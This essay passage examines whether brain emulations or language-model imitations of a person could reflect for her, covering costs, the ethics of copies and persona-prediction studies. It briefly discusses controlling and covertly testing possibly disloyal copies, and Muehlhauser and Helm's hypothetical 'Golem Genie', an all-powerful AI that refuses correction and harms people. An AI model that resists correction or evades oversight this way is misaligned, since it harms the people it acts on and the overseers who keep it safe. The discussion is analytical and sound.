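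They also tested the network without a body on 15 pathways whose effects biologists already know, and only seven passed outright. The neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump couldn't activate the neuron that drives the jump muscle until the researchers added an electrical connection by hand, because the connectome doesn't record connections of that type. A smell activated 68% of the cells in one part of the simulated fly's memory centre, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly. To fix this, they had to reduce one class of synapse to 15% of its strength.

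They could find these mistakes because biologists have spent decades recording from flies and switching individual cells on and off. In people, surgeons have recorded from about 100 neurons at once with a single probe, for 10 to 20 minutes during an operation. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be feasible. Modellers would therefore have to infer what the cells do from what they look like. Nobody knows how to do that yet, and it is the step furthest from completion.

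Learning is probably the hardest part to copy. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a simulated fly, driven by a copy of a fly's wiring, that walks and grooms itself. It can't form memories, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). Minnick and colleagues got their simulated fly to turn away from a smell it used to approach, but only by adding a learning rule for one set of synapses and using the version they had corrected by hand.

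A copy that can't learn would be useless for a long reflection. It might manage a few minutes of conversation, but it couldn't remember last week's argument, let alone change its mind over centuries. A copy that learns slightly wrongly could be worse. Antidepressants, lost sleep and a tiny difference in a single gene all affect how people think or feel, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* suggests that an emulation with imperfect learning rules might be "effectively drunk or insane". A small error might not show on the first day but could still determine what the copy believes after a thousand years, and nobody could check the result because no human has lived that long.

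The last step is to run the model with a body and surroundings. A brain with no sensory input and no body to move would not behave normally for long. Even the fly reached only 2% of the smells when the researchers replayed its leg movements with its senses switched off. A virtual body, a room and a screen might be enough for a person to read and argue, though someone would also have to model hormones and hunger, which affect thought too.

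Computers can almost handle a simulation the size of a human brain. One team has simulated 86 billion very simplified neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips, running 65 to 119 times slower than real time. This was more a test of the computers than a copy of a person, because the team estimated the wiring from brain scans that can't show individual cells.

Fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Researchers at Stanford plan to spend five years gathering data for a digital twin of the human brain, but *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026) notes doubts about whether the twin is feasible or would be useful. Superintelligent AI could greatly speed up this work, but by the forum post's estimate, the first human emulation would still come at least six months after such AI, and more plausibly a year or more after. Lab-grown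 neurons take months to mature, and researchers would want to emulate a mouse successfully before they destroyed a human brain, so the factions would have the AI's own answers long before any copy could start thinking.

### How fast, and at what cost?

In *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of emulations, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) expects the cost of running an emulation to rise roughly in proportion to its speed, up to at least a million times human speed.

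| Speed relative to a living brain | Calendar time for 1,000 subjective years | How long a one-minute wait feels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 years | 5 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1 year | 17 hours |
| 130,000 | 2.8 days | 3 months |
| 1,000,000 | 9 hours | almost 2 years |

The row for 130,000 is the speed that would fit MacAskill's 10,000 years into four weeks.

If Hanson is right, a faster reflection costs no more than a slow one. A copy that runs a thousand times faster costs a thousand times as much per hour, but it finishes in a thousandth of the time. Speed therefore drops out of the total:

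cost of the reflection = cost per hour at human speed × subjective hours

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the cost of running one copy at human speed at about $40,000 an hour, the price of renting roughly 20,000 high-end AI chips. A subjective year would cost about $350 million, and 10,000 years $3.5 trillion. If the price fell tenfold a year, as the price of running AI models has, those 10,000 years would cost $3.5 million after six years. The price will probably fall more slowly, because much of the saving on AI models comes from better algorithms, and an emulation can only use those that preserve whatever makes it a copy of a particular brain.

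The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 instances of a leading AI model, so using copies to prove theorems or search the literature would be very wasteful. If copies are worth making at all, they are worth making for judgements that only one particular person can make.

On today's chips, speed is the bigger problem. The simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and every chip has to finish one step before any can start the next. At ten times human speed, that leaves 10 microseconds for each step, but the calculation alone takes about 11. The post therefore estimates a limit of around five times human speed. At that speed, a four-week reflection would give the copy 20 weeks of thought, which is less than a university year.

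Hanson had specialised hardware in mind, so he could still be right. At a million times human speed, each step of the simulation would last a tenth of a nanosecond, in which light travels 3 cm. Signals take several milliseconds to cross a living brain, so distant parts of the computer could take several nanoseconds to exchange signals, but the whole machine would still have to fit within a few metres. Nobody has designed such a machine, though perhaps superintelligent AI could. For now, the four-week version of the long reflection depends on hardware and neuroscience that don't exist.

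### What a fast copy would miss

Suppose engineers do build the hardware, and a copy of the citizen runs at 130,000 times human speed. She wonders what her sister would say about the trillion digital minds, and sends her a message. Her sister replies a minute later, but by then the copy has waited three months. A conversation with a hundred exchanges would take her 25 years.

She could ask someone to pause her between messages so that she wouldn't notice the wait, but her four weeks would still run out. She could also talk to a fast copy of her sister, if her sister was willing to have one made. The two copies would need to run close together. Hanson calculates that people running at a thousand times human speed have to be within about 15 km of each other to meet in virtual reality without noticing a delay. At 130,000 times, the limit is about 115 metres, so the copies of people from every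 faction would have to share a building that somebody owns.

She would hardly ever get results from the outside world, since a week-long laboratory test would last about 2,500 years for her.

She would also run short of new experiences. People often change their minds about what matters after an illness or the birth of a child, but in a simulation, someone has to script whatever happens to her. An AI could invent new places and strangers endlessly, but it would then be choosing the events that shape her values, and it would need to have no preference about which values she ended up with.

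Even with all this, her mind might not last. Hanson expects brains to become inflexible within a few subjective centuries, as they adapt ever more closely to one way of doing things. He was thinking about workers who can no longer compete with younger ones, and nobody has observed a mind that old. But if he is right, no single copy could reflect for 10,000 years. The citizen would have to use a relay of perhaps fifty copies, each starting fresh, reading what the earlier ones wrote, and working for two hundred years. Each later copy would have to take the earlier copies' conclusions partly on trust.

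### Copies that report and retire

Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes blog post *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* describes how people might use such copies. A digital person could make temporary copies of herself, often running much faster than she does, to study a philosophical question, argue about it, and summarise their findings for her. She could see how copies with different experiences came to different views. She could also test herself for prejudice by having several copies hear the same argument from speakers who appear to differ in race or sex, and checking whether the copies react differently.

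The copies might cooperate because they care about the question as much as she does, because they think of her as the same person, or because they want a reward. Karnofsky suggests a pleasant virtual retirement run at a very slow speed, which needs little computing power.

Retirement adds proportionally less to the cost of a long task than a short one. If a copy works for a thousand subjective years and then retires for fifty at the same cost per subjective year, the retirement adds 5% to the bill. For a copy that works for a single hour, fifty years of retirement would cost more than 400,000 times as much as the work, so there would be strong pressure to switch it off. If cost is proportional to speed, running the retired copy slowly only postpones the expense, perhaps until computing is cheaper, because a subjective year costs the same at any speed. Running it slowly is also riskier, because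 at a thousandth of human speed, someone would have to keep the computer running for 50,000 calendar years to provide fifty subjective years of retirement.

Karnofsky's *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)* describes an awkward case. Someone orders a temporary copy of herself, goes to sleep, and wakes up in a hotel room. On a video call, the original explains to her that she is the copy. "I just wanted to make a copy to help with a report," she objects. She has three options: she can write her half of the report, have a good dinner and stop existing that night; she can do the work and then retire to a slower community; or she can stay at full speed as a sort of identical twin, in which case neither of them will be allowed to make a temporary copy again.

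### Would anyone be there?

If copies feel nothing, it hardly matters to them whether they retire or stop. Karnofsky thinks that a sufficiently detailed and accurate simulation of a person would be conscious. His main argument, in the Cold Takes *Digital People FAQ*, is a thought experiment in which a surgeon replaces one of Karnofsky's neurons with an electronic device that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did. Karnofsky behaves just as before. The surgeon then replaces all the other neurons, one at a time. Because the devices send the same signals as the neurons did, Karnofsky can't report that his thoughts are growing dimmer unless he would have said so anyway. At the end, the surgeon takes the network of devices out of his head and feeds it signals directly. It is now a digital copy, and he never noticed his consciousness fade.

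This shows that he would never *report* a change. A sceptic can reply that his experience faded and he lost the ability to notice. That is possible but strange, because he would be telling people about a vivid toothache, for the same reasons as ever, while feeling nothing. Another gap seems more important in practice. The argument assumes that the devices copy each neuron perfectly, but a real emulation would leave things out, as the fly models leave out most of the chemistry. If one of those things matters for consciousness, the argument doesn't cover the emulations that people would build.

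Karnofsky adds that his copy would insist that it was conscious, and would have the same reasons for saying so as he does. The insistence alone proves little, because a language model trained on his blog could also claim to be conscious, since people say such things when they write about themselves. The claim means more if it comes from the same processes that make the original person say it, as it would in an emulation but might not in an imitation of someone's writing.

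Karnofsky expects his view to be fairly common among philosophers of mind, though not universal. The question matters even if nobody is certain of the answer. If a society runs a thousand copies for a thousand subjective years each over four calendar weeks, and there is a 50% chance that copies are conscious, it is responsible, in expectation, for 500,000 years of conscious life.

### Does the original's consent count?

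Suppose the citizen agrees that her copies will study the question for a thousand years and then stop. Each copy wakes up with the same mind that made the promise. She remembers agreeing, and she knew then that she might wake up as a copy. Karnofsky thinks most people would argue this through with themselves before being copied, and that companies should ideally require them to. A person can also predict fairly well whether her copy will cooperate by asking herself whether she would.

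That gives her promise some force at first. But the original would get the answers while the copy did the work, and from then on the copy has her own life and interests. People who volunteer for medical trials can withdraw halfway, even though the person who agreed to the trial is the same person who undergoes it. It would be odd to give a copy less freedom. After three hundred years, the copy would have spent most of her existence on the task and would only faintly remember the promise made before it began.

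Karnofsky's rules for a decent digital society are much stricter than his sketch. In the *Digital People FAQ*, copies "have their own rights and don't owe anything to their creators". Each has its own money, full information about its situation, and a prepaid contract that keeps it running until at least a hundred years after its biological original was born. Nobody may change a copy's surroundings without its consent, and the owner of the computer must stop running any copy that asks to stop. Under rules like these, the citizen can only ask her copies to think for her, and some may refuse.

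### Is stopping a copy killing it?

Hanson predicts that emulations would instead regard a copy that ends after a short task as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember. In Karnofsky's sketch, the other self similarly points out that people lose consciousness every night, and in the morning someone wakes up with their memories. If the copy stops tonight, someone will wake up tomorrow with all of her memories except today's.

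This is fairly convincing for one day. Some people lose their memory of an evening to drink or an anaesthetic and don't think anyone died. Most of the copies in Hanson's forecast do tasks that last no more than a working day. A copy made for a long reflection would lose a thousand years, along with friends she made among the other copies and whatever she came to believe. She was made so that her values could develop, and the person who carries on wouldn't share them any more. If she has changed her mind about what makes a life worthwhile, that person's survival is no comfort to her.

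The report she leaves behind does little to change this, just as an author still dies even though her books may outlast her. Engineers also couldn't simply add her memories to the original's. Hanson assumes that brains are too complex to reorganise beyond a few simple tweaks, and merging two sets of memories would require far more than that.

A better option is to pause her and keep the file. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save a backup at least every five subjective minutes. A paused copy loses nothing if someone eventually restarts her, so storing a copy is much less serious than deleting one, provided someone intends to restart her. If nobody ever does, storing her has the same effect as deleting her.

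### Resets and repeats

Researchers would also want to reset copies to an earlier state, sometimes for good reasons. If a copy rejects the trillion minds after hearing the arguments in one order, they will want to know whether she would have accepted them after hearing the arguments in another. They can find out by returning her to the first morning and changing the order.

For the copy who had the first set of conversations, a reset is much the same as being stopped. The researchers could learn exactly as much by starting a second copy from the backup and letting the first one live on. Resetting her only saves them the cost of running her. If the first run made her miserable, that misery still happened, even though the reset erases her memory of it.

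Resets also make it easy to cheat. Suppose a copy has only a 5% chance of agreeing with the bliss faction in any one run. If the faction runs her 59 times, there is about a 95% chance that she agrees at least once, and it can publish that run and delete the others. The copy in the published run would be sincere. To prevent this, someone would have to keep a record of every run, which would also record every copy who had been erased.

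If two computers run the same copy of a person with the same inputs, she has every thought twice. The physicist Adrian Kent has questioned whether such repetition adds any moral weight. One reason to think it doesn't is that a second printing of a novel adds nothing to the story. Similarly, a computer that runs a copy on two identical circuits, in case one fails, doesn't seem to contain two people. But if someone had already tortured one copy, the fact that another would have an identical experience would be a poor excuse for torturing her too.

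People conducting a long reflection rarely have to settle this. Nobody learns anything new from an exact repeat, so there is little reason to run one except to check for computer faults. As soon as one copy hears a different argument, the two have different lives, and the excuse no longer applies. People who are unsure could avoid exact repeats and lose very little.

### Keeping control of a person

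If someone could correct and stop the citizen at will, as people can with human-controlled AI, she would be a prisoner. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, the philosophers Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad argue that a similar problem arises with any AI that merits moral consideration, because much of what people would do to keep it from causing harm, such as confining it, watching it or altering what it wants, might wrong it. They think it would be extremely difficult to prevent the AI from causing harm without wronging it, and that the obvious way to avoid both is not to create such AI.

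That option isn't open to someone who wants a copy of herself. Even a copy of a decent person might need that much control, because she might not stay decent after centuries in a box with enormous influence over the future. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* expresses doubt that even a perfect emulation would remain trustworthy in such odd circumstances. Hanson expects emulations to agree to occasional tests in simulations that they can't tell from reality. These tests would help people catch a disloyal copy, but they would also mean that a copy could never be sure whether the sister she was writing to was real.

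### A better copy has a better case for refusing

A copy is useful to the citizen only if it thinks as she would, and the more faithful it is, the better it can speak for her. Whether it could ever do so with authority is a separate question. But a more faithful copy also shares more of the traits that make it wrong to use her this way, such as her fear of death, her love for her family and her wish to decide how she spends her time. If the citizen would hate to spend a thousand years on someone else's question, a perfect copy would hate it too.

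Making the copy less faithful doesn't reliably solve the problem. The features that make her conscious may be quite different from those that make her reason like the citizen, so a botched emulation could be as capable of suffering as the citizen without having any of her judgement. The first human emulations would probably be the worst, because modellers would still be correcting the learning rules. Those copies would suffer most of the harm, and nobody could use their conclusions.

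One reply is that an AI might study the citizen and predict what her copy would conclude without running it, using some method that nobody experiences. This might work for the next few seconds of a conversation. To predict a thousand years of changing beliefs, though, the AI might need examples of such reflection, and people would have to run some copies to get them. The forum post raises the same worry about training a model to imitate an emulation using less compute, since the training data could include years of somebody's life.

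People could also use only willing copies and let them leave at any time. This answers most of the moral objection, because a person who freely spends her life on philosophy isn't a victim, but it could distort the result. Suppose a hundred copies consider the plan to create the trillion digital minds and split evenly. The fifty opponents conclude that it is wrong to manufacture minds to serve a purpose, and forty of them quit because they were made that way themselves. Of the sixty who stay to write the report, fifty are in favour, so the citizen reads that 83% of her copies support the plan. She would also need to hear from those who left, if they were willing to talk to her.

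The most promising reply is to make the copies' lives good. If they had friends, free time, interesting work and a secure retirement, many people might be glad to be one. This would add little to the cost of running them for a thousand years of thinking. The copies would then be more like citizens than research assistants, and they might reasonably want a say in what happens to the galaxy as well as a chance to advise the people who decide. Giving them that say could leave factions that had made fewer copies with less influence.

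The copies' right to leave would have to work without human help. At 130,000 times human speed, a copy who asked to stop at six in the evening, just after the last inspector went home, could wait more than two hundred years for an answer at nine the next morning. The software that runs her would have to grant the request, so she would depend entirely on whoever wrote that software.

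## How well do language models imitate a particular person?

The citizen may not want to wait for brain emulation, or to die in order to be emulated. She could have an imitation model of herself today, which is a language model that answers questions as she would, based on things she has said or written. No part of it corresponds to her brain.

To make an imitation of a particular person, developers interview her for a couple of hours, have her fill in long questionnaires, or collect her emails and essays. The simplest method is to paste this material into a model's instructions and tell the model to answer as she would. Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on many people's records and answers so that it gets better at predicting the answers from the records. They then test the model on answers they held back.

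Sometimes the model can find the answer to a question in a person's interview, because they mentioned it while talking about something else. Otherwise it has to infer the answer. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a survey question about whether someone has a supervisor at work. A participant who talked about being a full-time student probably doesn't have one. The study's interviews contained the answer to about one test question in ten, and relevant evidence for about four in ten.

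### A thousand interviews

The first version of that paper made the idea famous. It reported that the models matched people's survey answers 85% as well as the people did when they retook the survey two weeks later. The current version uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, starting with open questions such as a request for their life story. They then took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and played games for real money. Two weeks later they did it all again. The scores on 150 survey questions were:

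| Source of the answers | Share that matched the person's first answer |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, every time | 59.3% |
| Model with only facts such as age, sex and politics | 60.4% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Model fine-tuned on other participants' records and answers | 75.2% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

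The model with the interview and the survey answers was 92% as accurate as the people themselves (72.8 / 79.5). That figure overstates how closely it imitated each person, because always guessing the most common answer is already 75% as accurate (59.3 / 79.5). Only accuracy between 59.3% and 79.5% reflects knowledge of the individual, and the model covered about two thirds of that range, (72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3), which is still impressive for a long interview and a questionnaire.

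When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. So a lifetime of the citizen's letters might improve an imitation of her less than she would expect, at least on questions like these.

The model did worse on the games, in which players decided, for example, how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.29 with the interview and survey answers and 0.27 with only basic facts. Guessing the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own second attempts differed from their first by 0.21. Two hours of people describing themselves had not helped the model predict what they did with money. The citizen's imitation could therefore be a better guide to what she would say about the trillion digital minds than to what she would give up for them.

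### Accurate on average, and wrong about who differs from whom

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) got similar results from questionnaires alone. The researchers asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions, which took about two and a half hours, and built a "digital twin" of each person. The twins predicted answers to held-back questions with 71.7% accuracy. When people answered the same questions again, they reproduced their own earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy, so the twins reached 88% of the human figure. Random guessing scored 59.2%.

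Some of the same researchers then invited those people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared people with their twins on 164 measures, such as how willing they were to share an article. This was a harder test because many of the questions were unlike anything the twins had seen. The twins were 74.8% accurate. Models that had only 14 demographic facts about each person scored 74.6%, and a model that knew nothing about anyone scored 73.4%. Nearly 500 extra answers per person therefore raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points over demographics alone, a difference that could easily be chance.

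The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers to the same question averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the demographic models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the twins' answers rise and fall exactly in step with people's, and 0 would mean that there is no such relationship.

Accuracy can be good even when the correlation is this low, because most people give fairly ordinary answers and an ordinary guess is usually close. Suppose four people rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they agree that creating happy people makes the world better. Peng and colleagues calculate accuracy by dividing the average error by the range of the scale, which is 6 here, and subtracting the result from 1.

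| | Person A | Person B | Person C | Person D | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | | |
| Own answer two weeks later | 4 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 92% | 0.87 |
| Imitations of the first kind | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 83% | 0 |
| Imitations of the second kind | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 83% | 1 |

The first set of imitations is 91% as accurate as the people themselves, but it doesn't show who agrees more than whom. The second set is equally accurate, and although it puts everyone one point too high, it gets every difference between them right. Either set may satisfy a market researcher who wants to know whether a product will sell. The first doesn't satisfy the citizen, because she cares about her views where they differ from everyone else's. If the factions sent imitations of the first kind to argue about space, the bliss faction's imitations might care no more about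 bliss than the others did.

Tests of personality show the same problem. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (November 2026) found that models' predictions often stayed close to what they would have guessed about anybody, even when their average error was low. GPT-4 did best, but only on some traits.

Park and colleagues' current results look much better than a correlation of 0.20. On survey questions with graded answers, their best unaided model's answers correlated 0.64 with people's own, compared with 0.76 between people's own answers when asked again. The digital-twin study had found that twins resembled a generic model more than the people they imitated. When Park and colleagues repeated this check, their richer imitations agreed with their own person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time. A newer model probably explains only part of the difference, since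 Peng and colleagues tried several newer ones and gained almost nothing. The questions may matter more, because someone's views on abortion and churchgoing help predict her other answers on a social survey much better than her reaction to a hiring algorithm.

How well her imitation would answer the question about the trillion digital minds depends on which of these the question resembles. The question is new to her, so the imitation may do badly.

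### Errors that look like improvements

One Twin-2K-500 question describes a flu that kills 10% of the people who catch it, and a vaccine that prevents the flu but kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of their twins did. Refusing is an example of what psychologists call omission bias, since people seem to mind causing a death more than allowing one.

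Many philosophers think that killing someone is worse than letting someone die. A copy that drops this view has different morals from the original, and would carry them into every later argument about, say, whether to risk creating miserable minds. The view may be mistaken, in which case the citizen might be glad of a copy that doesn't share it. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were generally more rational and better informed than the people they imitated, and Park and colleagues found that interviews did not reduce this difference in the money games.

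The twins in the large study were also more accurate for political moderates and for people with more education and higher incomes. Richer data may shrink some of these gaps. In Park and colleagues' study, the gaps by education and income were no bigger for the best simulations than for people's own answers when they were asked the same questions again. But if models imitate unusual people least accurately, a reflection carried out by imitations would lose many of the views that most needed to be heard.

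### Sending a representative

People have begun sending imitations of themselves to deliberate for them. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public website where each user has an AI agent that interviews them and keeps notes. At intervals the user has chosen, the agent looks through the open discussions, joins those on which it thinks it knows enough to represent the user, and writes an opinion in the user's name. Agents can also propose joint statements, and every agent ranks the proposals. The site picks a winner with the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the proposals in pairs.

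Users can inspect, rewrite or withdraw any of their agent's contributions. A weekly email points them to the one that seems most likely to misrepresent them. Even so, only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site had ever revised an opinion.

They may have been content, but there are reasons to doubt it. Opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike (0.745 on a measure where 1 means identical) than opinions they wrote after an interview with the user on the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes about a user did not make the agent's opinions more distinctive. The comparison with interviews is rough, because only 33 opinions followed one and users who sit through an interview may be unusual. But it fits the other evidence that models fall back on their own default views when they know too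 little about a person.

If a user does correct her agent, the site can't distinguish a mistake by the agent from a change in her views. The correction also applies only to future opinions, so similar opinions the agent has already given elsewhere remain uncorrected.

Inspection works best for views that the user already holds. The citizen can read "she opposes the trillion minds" and correct it if it's wrong. But if an imitation reports that she *would* oppose them after a thousand years of thought, she can't test that forecast against her current view, because the thousand years were supposed to change her mind.

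Patients who can't speak can't correct a wrong guess about what they want. Doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would have chosen, and relatives often guess wrong, according to a review cited in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*. In 2014, the philosophers Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed that a statistical model could predict the patient's choice from the preferences of similar people. Critics objected that a patient's treatment should depend on her own values, not on what people of her age and religion tend to want. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed fine-tuning a language model on material such as the patient's own writing. Nobody has built a working version, and *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, which defends the idea,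 still describes it as something its proponents envision.

The predictor would have to go a little beyond what the patient said when she was well, because serious illness changes what people want. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. A model could be right about what the healthy woman would have chosen for herself and wrong about what the sick woman wants now. A long reflection asks for a far bigger leap of the same kind. (Whether even a correct prediction would have any authority over her is a separate matter.)

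### When nobody corrects the copy

In nearly all of these tests, the model answers one question at a time and its earlier guesses don't affect later ones, whereas a copy that reflects has to build on its own conclusions. Research on a model called Centaur suggests how much difference this makes.

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an open language model on more than 10 million choices that 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur imitates experimental subjects in general rather than a particular person, but it can take a subject's earlier choices into account. It predicted new subjects' choices better than psychologists' specialised models did in all but one of the experiments compared. When the log scores are converted to probabilities, Centaur gave roughly 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the specialised models. It could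 also still predict choices when the story in an experiment was changed from spaceships to magic carpets.

In that test, Centaur was always given what the person had actually done so far. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) instead gave it its own earlier choices. In one task, one slot machine paid out 80% of the time and another 20%, and the odds swapped after 50 turns. People notice within several turns and switch. Centaur shifted only weakly toward the better machine, and in some runs it kept playing the worse one to the end.

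Accurate prediction can hide such a failure. A model that always predicts that a person will repeat her last choice will be right on nearly every turn, because she seldom switches. But when the model runs on its own previous choices instead of hers, it will repeat its first choice forever.

Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur run freely in three tasks, and thought it behaved much like people. Both teams used a task about when to explore an unfamiliar option, but they reached opposite conclusions from different statistics. The critics' slot-machine result has a weakness, since they compared Centaur with a simple mathematical learner, not with new human data. But Centaur also made far more errors than people in a card-sorting task it hadn't trained on.

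*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour with no account of the thinking that produces it. Namazova and colleagues don't mind this in a simulator. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without explaining how they fold, and biologists find it very useful, but they can check its predictions against real proteins. If an imitation thought for centuries, we would almost immediately lose any such way to check it, so it would matter a great deal whether it reached its conclusions in anything like the way the citizen would. An emulation would at least start from the workings of her brain.

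### Predicting a change of mind

A model can predict what a citizen says today without being able to predict what would change her mind. In 2026, several teams tested whether models can predict such changes.

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) makes the closest comparison between individual people and models' predictions of them. The researchers asked 391 people in Britain for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. Each person read three Reddit comments on a topic and then gave their view again. The researchers had six language models predict each person's second answer from the same comments and a profile of that person's demographics and personality.

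When the models were also given the person's first answer, five of the six showed no overall lean in either direction, but their average errors were still between 0.64 and 0.82 points on a five-point scale. Without the first answer, all six failed. The profiles made no consistent difference. Real people changed their views less often than the models predicted, but by a larger amount when they did. The models did not correctly predict which comments people would find convincing.

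That last failure seems the most serious for a long reflection, in which a person might hear thousands of arguments and change their mind because of three or four. A copy that drifts slightly towards everything it reads would reach its conclusions for reasons other than the arguments that would have persuaded the original. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) likewise found that models change their answers more readily than people do after seeing what others think.

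Past answers help models imitate people in other fields too. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), imitations of companies' finance chiefs predicted each chief's survey answers, but only weakly for those who had never taken the survey before. Much of what looks like knowledge of a person may be extrapolation from her last known views.

In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a representative group of people, give them balanced information and time to discuss it, and survey them again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) notes that average opinion often moves substantially between the two surveys. South Korea held a deliberative poll in 2017 on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), Jang, Min and colleagues tried to reproduce it with 498 agents built from the records of real people who had answered the first survey. The agents read both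 sides' arguments and debated in groups of six.

Among people who took a side, support for finishing the reactors was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after the information stage, and 59.2% after three days of discussion. The agents' starting support ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model. After the debates it ranged from 31% to 49%, so with all six models a majority opposed finishing the reactors, contrary to the real panel, even though every model could give the panel's recommendation when asked directly.

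The debates also made less difference than they appeared to. When each agent talked only to itself, support ended up within 9 points of where it ended after a debate. Jang and colleagues also showed each agent an argument against its position and told it that the argument came from its own previous turn. Between 81% and 93% switched sides. This would be a serious problem for any plan in which copies read notes from earlier copies, because one bad note could convert all the later ones.

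Each of these agents was given only five facts about the person it imitated, such as age and party. Agents built from two-hour interviews might do better. The agents' debates also lacked the experts and moderators of the real event. Jang and colleagues had only group totals for the later surveys, so they couldn't check whether any agent's views changed in the same way as its person's. Hundreds of people might have changed their minds in opposite directions while the panel's figure stayed at 59%.

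### The missing test

No published study seems to have tested whether imitations of particular people change their opinions as those same people did over days of real deliberation. Much of the data for such a study already exists. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyses three deliberative polls that surveyed participants before and after. Some also surveyed a control group twice without having it deliberate, and one has data linking what each discussion group said to how its members' opinions shifted.

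Researchers would have to add the imitations. They could interview every participant a month before the event and survey them twice to measure how much their answers vary on their own. Each person's model would then read the same briefing, take part in a simulated discussion and make a forecast, which the researchers would keep sealed until the event was over. They would survey people immediately afterwards and again six months later, because some changes of mind don't last.

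The researchers should score how well the models predict changes of opinion, because final opinions are too easy to predict. If 80 out of 100 people keep their original view, a forecast that nobody changes their mind is right 80% of the time. The models would also have to beat a forecast that everyone shifts by the group's average. Finally, the researchers could test whether one person's model predicts another person's change of mind. If a retired welder's model predicts the citizen's change as well as her own model does, then hers captures only how people in general react to the briefing.

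Even a perfect forecast would look mediocre, because changes are hard to measure. Suppose people's answers correlate 0.76 with their own answers two weeks later, as on Park and colleagues' graded questions, and 0.60 with their answers after the event. If answers vary equally widely each time, the share of the measured variation in change that is real is

(0.76 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.40

Only 40% of the variance in the measured changes reflects real change, and the rest is random variation in people's answers. Even if a model predicted every real change exactly, its predictions would correlate only √0.40, or about 0.63, with the measured changes. Researchers could raise this limit by asking several questions about each issue and averaging the answers.

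There might also be no single conclusion that the citizen would reach. If her model runs 100 times with different discussion partners, and supports the trillion minds in 55 runs and opposes them in 45, she can learn at most that her conclusion depends on her partners. She can attend the real event only once, so nobody can check the other 99 runs. But the organisers could assign people to groups at random and see whether the models correctly predict how much the group affects people's conclusions.

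A model that passed would show that it can predict a few days of thought. To test predictions over decades, researchers could use private diaries. They would train a model only on text from before, say, 1970, show it what an unknown woman wrote in her diary in her twenties, ask what she believed at sixty, and check the answer against her later diaries. However, marriage, work and illness would have caused much of the change in her beliefs, and a simulated copy might experience none of those.

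## How would a simulated person's deliberation guide an AI?

So far the citizen's copy has been an adviser that thinks for a thousand years and reports back before the citizen votes. Some older proposals skip the vote. People would build an AI whose goal is to do whatever a person would decide after deliberating. In most versions nobody would have to run the copy, because the AI would only need a good idea of what the copy would say.

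Using a simulated person's deliberation to guide an AI is a form of indirect normativity, which means telling an AI to follow the outcome of a specified process of deliberation instead of giving it a list of values. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of "what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions" and points readers to a chapter of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

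*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) illustrates the risk of giving an AI a list of values by imagining a "Golem Genie", which has enormous power but no common sense and will enforce any moral theory throughout the universe. If someone tells it to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating one wonderful experience forever. Even people who wanted to maximise pleasure might regret this, but the genie doesn't accept corrections. An equally powerful and literal AI with the goal of minimising suffering might painlessly kill everyone. One that had to satisfy people's desires might rewire them to want only to lie on the ground. An AI that instead follows a process of deliberation could end up with better values than its designers had, if they described the process well enough.

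### What people would want if they knew more

The best-known proposal comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004), which distinguishes a person's decision from their "volition". Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is actually in box B. His decision is box A, but his volition is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. An AI that followed his volition would give him box B.

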